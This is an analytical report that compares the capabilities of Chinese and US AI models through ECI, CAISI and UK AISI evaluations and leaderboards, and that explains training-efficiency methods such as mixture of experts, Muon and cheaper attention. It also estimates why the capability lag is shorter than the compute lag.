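A score of 60% means little unless one knows how hard the test was. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Each model gets one number, its capability $C$. Each benchmark gets two, as scaling01 explains. Its difficulty $D$ is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope $a$ describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve:

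$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the second model would score 95%, so the benchmark would separate the two much better. A fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

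This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at exactly 130 and 150, respectively, apparently because Epoch AI uses these two models to fix the scale.

A single overall score also hides differences between skills, since a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same score as one that is average at both.

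### Seven months on average

Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap may date from GPT-4, which Epoch AI says led the index for about a year, longer than any model since.

The lag shrinks when a Chinese lab releases a better model, then grows until the next release. The table below lists Chinese models that set a national record and how much earlier a US model first scored higher. The scores come from a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, except for K3's, which is scaling01's unofficial calculation.

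| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US model above it | Months since its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |

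The lags show no clear trend, and differences of two or three months mean little. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart and their scores differ by less than two points, but their lags differ by three months because GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by almost two points between Epoch AI's two tables. scaling01 found that OpenAI's models improved by 14.3 points a year. At that rate, an error of three points would change a lag by two and a half months.

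Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were mostly Chinese, and they trailed closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Epoch AI compares those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart, so the lag seems about twice as large when described in points as when described in months.

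### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and found it about eight months behind the US frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI's statistical model is simpler than the ECI's. It uses individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives each task a difficulty but no slope. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

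The gap varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | not given | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
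| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | School competition problems | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |

CAISI's earlier evaluations showed a similar pattern. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. That December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics contests, 93% to 92%, but solved 56% of the SWE-Bench Verified problems, compared with GPT-5's 63%.

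### Objections to the CAISI result

Two of the nine benchmarks weren't public. CAISI built PortBench itself and hasn't released it, so outsiders can't check whether it is fair. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made ARC-AGI-2, keeps the version that CAISI used mostly secret. These benchmarks strongly affect the result because CAISI weighted each domain equally, and cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. As a result, the three benchmarks with the widest gaps carried about half the weight. CAISI also tested V4-Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the rest of its score.

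Much of this criticism can be answered. Developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen, so secret benchmarks are harder to game than public ones. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. Giving more weight to the mathematics contests wouldn't help much, since scores close to 100% barely separate the models.

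GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has almost the same scores as DeepSeek's V4-Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench and the hacking challenges. This suggests that cheaper models from either country do worse on long, difficult tasks, which is a simpler explanation for V4-Pro's PortBench result than DeepSeek tuning it to the public benchmarks.

CAISI's cost comparison has a different weakness. It compared V4-Pro with only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding US models that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token. Excluding the expensive models makes DeepSeek's price advantage look smaller than it would against the average US model, but the comparison is still useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest US alternative of similar quality. Even against GPT-5.4 mini, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The cost comparison doesn't affect the eight-month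 estimate.

CAISI also isn't a neutral party, since it belongs to the department that administers the chip export controls. In the 2025 NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". Independent confirmation is therefore useful, and Epoch AI's seven-month average lag provides some.

### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

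The drop from eight months to six is probably not all real progress. Outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2's scores were within the margin of error of V4-Pro's on nearly every benchmark they shared. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 got 42% and V4-Pro got 44%. CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning from its tests, where V4-Pro had done badly, and added a new cybersecurity benchmark.

CAISI seems to have tried to get good results out of GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics contests and reported that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

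### Why the measures disagree about Kimi K3

When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that the commanding US lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six- to eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

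The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index supports them, since it puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on scaling01's ECI calculation. Fitting smooth trends to each country's models, instead of comparing K3 with its nearest US neighbours, gives gaps of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on ECI.

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and fairly short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and does not adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the data, and K3's ECI score includes advanced mathematics, factual recall and chess puzzles. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below the seven-month-old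 GPT-5.2 Pro.

The two indexes usually agree quite well, so a model's score on one can be used to predict its score on the other. From K3's Artificial Analysis score, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3, about the same as GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old. The direct calculation then gave 155.5. K3 therefore seems weaker in general than its performance on everyday work suggests, although the prediction's 80% interval included the lower score.

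Kimi K3's strength in office work isn't just a product of training for public tests, because it also came second on AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private. It scored 1,543, close to the 1,574 of the leader, Claude Fable 5.

The ECI estimate is the better one to compare with training compute because it covers more abilities. It is still rough, since it mixes Epoch AI's first results with scores that Moonshot reported itself. Its 90% interval corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so K3 may be about as good as expected for a Chinese model in July 2026.

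### Cyber tasks

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3 only on cyber tasks. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the US frontier but better than GLM-5.2.

In one test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best US models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, for about 20 of the flaws, while K3 could not do so for any. In another test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models got past step 28. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable US models did so in six and seven.

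The assessment doesn't convert these results into months. UK AISI's broader estimate of the lag on cyber tasks is four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models a little, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### Leaderboards and DeepSeek's own estimates

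Stanford University's AI Index reportedly found a gap of 2.7% between the best US and Chinese models on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of about 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

Such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time. Near the top of a benchmark, a few points can take months to gain, and preference votes depend partly on style and on questions that most good models can answer. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, even though the best of them was close to first place.

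DeepSeek's own estimates also vary widely. The company reportedly put its lag at three to six months in the V4 report, while its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said 12 to 18 months. If Liang's figure is genuine, it could be a forward-looking lag, which would explain part of the difference.

### What could bias the estimates

Release dates don't show when labs began using their models internally. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7. Chinese labs also use new models before releasing them, so only the difference between US and Chinese delays affects the lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag.

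If Chinese labs tuned their models to public benchmarks more than US labs do, Chinese models would look better than they are. However, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning as standard across the industry, with many labs buying training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It also says that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is probably narrower than the leading US models, so it may be weaker outside the usual tests.

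US safeguards, by contrast, make the gap in cyber tasks smaller for users of the public models than CAISI's figures imply. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on US models when it measured their capabilities, because the models would otherwise have refused some tasks. The public versions keep those safeguards on.

Capability scores also mostly ignore how much time and money a model needs. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Opus 4.8 and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. scaling01 argues that counting efficiency would widen the US lead. For DeepSeek, it might narrow the lead, since V4-Pro cost only $0.04 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. That comparison uses prices, though, which also depend on how much profit each company wants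 to make.

### Has the lag changed?

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 7 months on average, 2023–2025 | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 | Roughly unchanged |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months for V4-Pro, spring 2026 | 6 months for GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Slightly narrower, but different tests |
| UK AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months, early 2025 | 4 to 7 months, 2026 | Narrower |
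| LiveBench | 15% in early 2026, 9% in May | 3% in October 2026 | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3 points in August 2026 | 18 points in November 2026 | Wider, but different method |

The ECI figure for GLM-5.3 comes second-hand from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which attributes it to an Epoch AI report comparing the model with Claude Opus 5.5. If the figure is right, the lag on the ECI, the broadest measure, has hardly changed since 2023. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, interprets the ECI the same way and says China is nowhere close to catching up in general capability.

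The gap changed most on the Artificial Analysis index. In August, GLM-5.3 and K3 both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In between, Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. The new tests therefore explain part of the change, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also released stronger models since August.

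The lag may grow further. Tom's Hardware reports forecasts that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad and US labs have made their models harder to copy from. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks chips. A strong release from DeepSeek or Moonshot could shorten the lag again, as K2.6 did in April 2026.

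## Which methods let Chinese labs train with less compute?

The largest documented savings come from mixture-of-experts models, which are built out of many small experts, and from a newer optimiser called Muon. In DeepSeek's tests, a mixture-of-experts model matched a dense one with about 40% of the compute. In Moonshot's tests, Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard optimiser.

Most of the other well-known methods hardly change the number of training operations. Some let chips do the same arithmetic faster, and others make the finished model cheaper to run. Labs call all of this efficiency, so it is easy to mistake lower running costs for a reduction in training compute.

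| Method | What it mainly saves | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Operations, in training and serving | 60% less than a dense model |
| Muon | Operations in training | About half, compared with AdamW |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Chip time | Up to half the time for the multiplications it covers |
| Communicating while computing | Chip time | 1.5- to 1.7-fold faster serving in DeepSeek-V4 |
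| Latent attention | Memory in serving | About 42-fold smaller cache in Kimi K3 |
| Sparse attention, with other V4 changes | Operations and memory on long texts | 73% fewer operations per token at a million tokens |
| Linear attention | Operations and memory on long texts | Up to 3.9-fold smaller cache in Kimi K3 |

### Many small experts

Early mixture-of-experts models often had only 8 or 16 experts and sent each token to one or two of them. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identified two problems with this design. Each expert had to cover many unrelated subjects, and several experts had to learn the same common knowledge, because a token sent to one expert can't use what another has learned.

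DeepSeek addressed the first problem by cutting the experts into smaller pieces and activating more of them. With 16 experts and two active, the router can choose among 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four gives 64 small experts with eight active, which takes the same amount of arithmetic but allows 4.4 billion combinations. For the second problem, DeepSeek added shared experts, which process every token and can hold the common knowledge. The router activates fewer of the other experts to keep the amount of arithmetic the same.

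Dai and colleagues first compared small models on 12 benchmarks. Their 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as a model that used GShard, Google's older mixture-of-experts design, and had 1.5 times the expert parameters and expert computation. The new design therefore saved about a third of the expert computation.

The saving over a dense model is larger. DeepSeek had already trained a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took

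$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

It then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on the same text. The two models performed comparably on benchmarks, but training the second took about 40% as much computation, or 3.4e22 FLOP. This corresponds to about 2.8 billion active parameters by the formula.

The sparse model can keep up because it has more than twice as many parameters to store what it learns, but uses only a small part of them for each token. Training a dense model with 16 billion parameters on this text would have taken 1.9e23 FLOP, almost six times as much. The drawback is that the chips have to hold all 16 billion parameters in memory.

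The comparison is fairly clean because both models trained on the same text, so better data can't explain the result. But it uses benchmark scores instead of loss, and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. In a preliminary test of a 145-billion-parameter version, DeepSeek matched its dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation, and perhaps as little as 18.2%.

When designing Kimi K2, Moonshot measured how the total number of experts affected loss, keeping eight routed experts and one shared expert active. At the same training compute, models with more experts had a lower loss. According to *Kimi K2*, a model with eight times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a loss of 1.5 as a model with 48 times as many. A model with 32 times as many needed only 1.15 times as much compute as the model with 48 times as many.

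The returns from adding experts diminish quickly, while each additional expert takes up memory and makes it harder to spread the work evenly. Moonshot chose 384 experts for K2, with eight active, a ratio of 48.

### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon instead adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. It averages the recent proposed changes, which are usually strong in a few directions and weak in most others, and rescales the average so that every direction has about the same strength.

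*DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek does this. It first scales the matrix of proposed changes down so that no direction has a strength above 1, then adjusts the matrix in ten steps. Each step changes the strength $s$ of a direction to

$$s_{\text{new}} = as + bs^3 + cs^5$$

For the first eight steps, DeepSeek sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. A direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. These values make the strength swing around 1 instead of settling there, so DeepSeek uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the last two steps. The ten steps add little arithmetic because Muon runs only once per training step, and each training step covers many tokens.

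The evidence for the saving comes from Moonlight, a small mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot trained with Muon. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports on those experiments, in which Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. (Pandaily's headline gives Moonlight ten times its real size, which is about 3 billion active parameters and 16 billion in total.)

The twofold figure depends on how well Moonshot tuned AdamW for the comparison, since a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the saving. The figure also comes from models much smaller than the flagships. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon but didn't train a second K2 with AdamW, which would have doubled the cost. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the saving was still twofold at that size.

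When Muon is used on a large model, the scores that attention assigns to earlier tokens can grow out of control. Moonshot therefore added QK-Clip, which shrinks the responsible parameters when the scores get too large. According to *Kimi K2*, the model then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of V4 and avoids the problem by normalising the inputs to attention.

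A lab that combined Muon with sparse experts would need, at best, about a fifth of the compute used to train a dense model with AdamW. This estimate assumes that the two savings multiply in full, but DeepSeek and Moonshot measured them separately.

### Doing the same arithmetic in less time

Training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers saved chip time but left the FLOP count unchanged. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so small values can round to zero. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and gave each group its own scale, so that one very large value would affect only its own group. It also added up the results in higher precision. To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on roughly a trillion tokens each. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training, according to the V3 report.

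Even with 8-bit arithmetic, V3 achieved only about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic. V3 is a mixture of experts and ran on chips with slower links, so the 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for time the model lost to communication.

DeepSeek also reduced that lost time by having the router choose each token's experts from at most four machines. Without this limit, the experts could be spread across more machines, and sending the token to all of them would make more use of the slow network between machines.

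DeepSeek then designed a schedule called DualPipe to overlap the remaining communication between chips with computation. The layers of a large model are spread over many chips, and each batch of text passes through them in turn. DualPipe feeds in batches from both the first and last chips and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While the data for one batch is in transit, the chips work on the other. Since communication in V3 would otherwise have taken about as long as the arithmetic, overlapping the two could at most have doubled the training speed.

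For V4, DeepSeek dropped the limit on machines and split the experts into small waves so that computation and communication overlap more finely. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this method runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that lacks it in general serving, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning, where the model often processes only a few answers at once.

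DeepSeek also calculates that, for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. V3's H800s each averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, so at that pace V4-Pro would need roughly 55 gigabytes per second. The H800's links inside a machine are much faster than this, but the network between machines is slower than those links.

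Chips also sit idle when some experts receive more tokens than others, because every chip has to wait for the busiest one. For K3, Moonshot wrote software that keeps a few spare expert slots on each group of chips and assigns the work so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. K3 also compresses tokens to half their usual width before sending them to the routed experts. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this halves the traffic between chips and makes a pool of 896 experts practical.

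### Cheaper attention

Attention requires the model to store a key and a value for every earlier token. The model compares each key with the current token and uses the corresponding value if they match. The stored keys and values are called the cache, and both its size and the work of searching it grow with the length of the text.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, shrinks the cache. The model stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. In K3, the vector takes 1,152 bytes, while separate keys and values for all 96 of the layer's attention heads would take 49,152. If all of K3's 93 layers used ordinary attention, a million-token text would need about 4.6 terabytes of cache, enough to fill the memory of more than 30 Nvidia H200s. With latent attention in every layer, it would need about 107 gigabytes. But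 the model still compares each token with every earlier one, so latent attention saves little arithmetic in training.

DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. In V3.2, a small scoring network that takes little compute first picks out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the full attention calculation uses only those. V4 also merges neighbouring tokens into single entries before searching them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in 21 layers of V4-Flash, each token attends to at most 512 selected entries, while another 20 layers have no selection step but merge every 128 tokens into one entry. In those 20 layers, a text of a million tokens becomes about 7,800 entries. V4 also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most.

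Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size, 128-by-128 matrix in each attention head, so the work per token doesn't increase as the text gets longer. For each new token, the head first scales down the matrix's old contents, at a different rate for each row. It then removes what the matrix currently returns for the token's key, so that similar keys don't interfere with each other, and writes in the new value.

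A matrix of that size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so Moonshot uses latent attention in roughly every fourth layer of K3. This mixture makes the cache at most 3.9 times smaller than using latent attention in every layer would. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixture uses more memory, because the matrices are the same size regardless of the text's length.

### Why V4's 27% is a serving figure

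*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, when generating text with a million tokens already in context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs. This figure is for running the finished model and doesn't measure the compute used to train it.

By a rough calculation, attention would have to make up around four-fifths of V3.2's computation at this length, so the comparison between the two models depends heavily on how long the text is. Serving takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro needs at least 98 billion operations per token. If V4-Pro's total is at most 27% of V3.2's, V3.2 must need at least 360 billion. Its 37 billion active parameters account for only about 74 billion of those, and the rest would be attention.

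More efficient attention saves little compute in pre-training, where most texts are relatively short. When DeepSeek trained V3 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, attention took up about 28 billion of the 250 billion operations per token, so eliminating those operations would have saved only 11%. V4-Pro also has more active parameters than V3.2, so it needs about a third more operations per training token, excluding attention.

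V4-Flash is better evidence of a reduction in training compute. Its pre-training took 2.5e24 FLOP, about a quarter less than the 3.3e24 that DeepSeek used for V3, the model V3.2 is built on. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base version still beat V3.2's base version on most benchmarks. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text as V3, so better or more varied data could account for part of the gain.

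Attention methods that use less compute on long texts can also help with reinforcement learning, because they let a lab run more long attempts on the same chips. The effect could be large for K3, whose post-training may have added substantially to its training compute.

### Is Kimi K3's training 2.5 times as efficient?

In its launch post on Kimi, Moonshot attributes K3's claimed 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 to a new attention design, changes to how layers share information, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data.

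According to a newsletter's summary of the Kimi K3 technical report, the figure comes from scaling-law curves. Labs usually produce such curves by training a series of smaller models with each recipe and plotting their loss against compute. The summary doesn't include the sizes of Moonshot's test models or specify what text Moonshot used to measure their loss.

Moonshot has published a separate result for one of the changes, Attention Residuals. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running sum, which dilutes the output of early layers. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that this matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the other changes together must account for a factor of two.

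Sparser experts probably account for little of the 2.5-fold gain. K3 has 56 times as many routed experts as it activates, up from 48 in K2, and in Moonshot's K2 tests, a larger increase from 32 to 48 gave only a 1.15-fold gain. Muon's main saving can't be part of the 2.5-fold gain either, because K2 already used Muon, although K3 has a refined version that treats each attention head separately. That leaves Kimi Delta Attention, the compressed experts, and the training methods and data. Moonshot doesn't appear to have said how much each contributed.

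The figure is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect the choice of data. A model predicts text better if the text resembles what it was trained on. If Moonshot measured the loss on text closer to K3's training data than to K2's, the comparison would favour K3 even if the new recipe used compute no more efficiently.

The gain could also be smaller at full size. *Complex KDA* (2026) fitted scaling laws to Kimi Delta Attention, and the results depended somewhat on the assumed lowest possible loss. The paper warns that larger experiments could still change the fits noticeably. Its largest model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, and K3's run used about 40,000 times as much compute. Moonshot very likely tested larger models than the paper did, but it still had to extrapolate.

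*Complex KDA* also reported that small models with this kind of attention lost some of their advantage over ordinary ones when trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. This could affect K3. If it was trained on 35 trillion tokens, that is about 340 per active parameter, compared with the roughly 20 usually considered optimal for a dense model. However, the paper's fitted curves don't clearly show the decline, so it may not matter much for large models.

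A 2.5-fold gain from so many simultaneous changes is believable, but it is the developer's own figure. Outsiders can't check it from K3's weights alone, because they would need to train models with both recipes and both datasets.

### Where the methods came from

Much of this work began in the United States. Google researchers built the first very large mixture-of-experts language models, GShard and Switch Transformer. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of shared experts to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others at Microsoft. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his collaborators developed Muon, which Moonshot adapted for large models. Nvidia built support for 8-bit training into the H100.

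The attention methods have more mixed origins. DeepSeek developed latent attention and the form of sparse attention used in V3.2. SemiAnalysis traces Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention through a series of earlier designs to linear attention, which researchers in Switzerland helped develop. The design just before it, Gated DeltaNet, came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 also uses a method that lets attention ignore irrelevant text, for which *DeepSeek-V4* cites OpenAI among others.

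Chinese labs also build on each other's published work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention and improves on DeepSeek-V3's method for balancing load between experts. V3 adjusts the router by a fixed amount after each training step, while K3 calculates the correction needed from the distribution of the router's scores.

Several US labs are known to use mixtures of experts. Google says its Gemini models have used them since version 1.5, and xAI's Grok-1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do too. Meta also gave Llama 4 a shared expert and trained the model using 8-bit arithmetic. Anthropic hasn't published the architecture of its Claude models.

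US labs can adopt any method that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, and their closed models may already use most of these methods. Chinese labs can't copy unpublished US methods as easily. A list of known methods will therefore make Chinese labs look more efficient relative to US labs than they are, because it leaves out the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret.

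## Why is the capability lag shorter than the compute lag?

The capability lag is shorter partly because training methods improve every year, so a Chinese lab today needs less compute to match last year's US model than the US lab needed to build it. At plausible rates of improvement, a lab with a twentieth of the compute would trail by about 14 months in capability, compared with two years if methods did not improve. The measured lag is about seven months, which leaves a roughly fourfold reduction in compute to explain. Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably explains some of that reduction. Errors in measuring compute and capability could account for much of the rest.

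### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method needs a third as much compute for the same result, a lab that adopts it triples its effective compute without buying any chips.

Suppose frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. If the US lab has 20 times the compute and both labs use equally good methods, the Chinese lab's lag is

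$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 13.5} \approx 1.15 \text{ years}$$

or about 14 months. In that time, the US lab's compute grew 5.6-fold and its methods became 3.5 times as efficient, which together make 20. A lag of seven months is worth only a factor of 4.6 ($13.5^{7/12}$), so a factor of 4.4 is left over.

This is an illustration, because all of the inputs are uncertain. Threefold a year is a common assumption for gains in algorithmic efficiency, and Moonshot claims a similar 2.5-fold gain between Kimi K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. The switch to reasoning models may have cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten, so a rate such as sixfold a year is also possible for the years that include the switch. The compute ratio for the best US models of mid-2026 could be from 10 to 60.

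| Compute ratio | Yearly efficiency growth | Expected lag with equal methods | Factor left over at a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3-fold | 11 months | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6-fold | 8 months | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3-fold | 14 months | 4.4 |
| 20 | 6-fold | 11 months | 2.9 |
| 60 | 3-fold | 19 months | 13 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 15 months | 9 |

With a tenfold gap and sixfold progress, there is almost nothing left to explain.

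Comparing pairs of equally capable models avoids having to know how fast compute grows. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 141.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6. That version of R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and took about an eighth of the compute to train. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would explain a 1.3-fold reduction over three months, leaving a factor of about six unexplained. GLM-5.1 came out eight months after GPT-5 and almost exactly matched its score. If GLM-5.1 uses GLM-5's base model, its pre-training took about a tenth of the 6.6e25 FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively lists for GPT-5. At the same rate, better methods would explain a twofold reduction, leaving a factor of almost five unexplained. Both US compute figures are rough, but they point to a real reduction unless they are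 several times too high.

### Inventing better methods

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a lab could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. It could invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or learn from its rivals' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

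A shortage of compute does push a lab to look for savings. Smaller training runs also make it cheaper to gamble on an untested method, since less is lost if the run fails. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO as examples of good research. (GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer is.)

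But finding new methods also takes compute, and most of a lab's compute spending goes to experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute at larger scale. US labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that invention probably favours the labs with more compute.

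Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is slightly more generous. It describes the two countries' access to talent as very similar and Chinese labs as probably a little more efficient out of necessity. That is still far less than a fourfold advantage.

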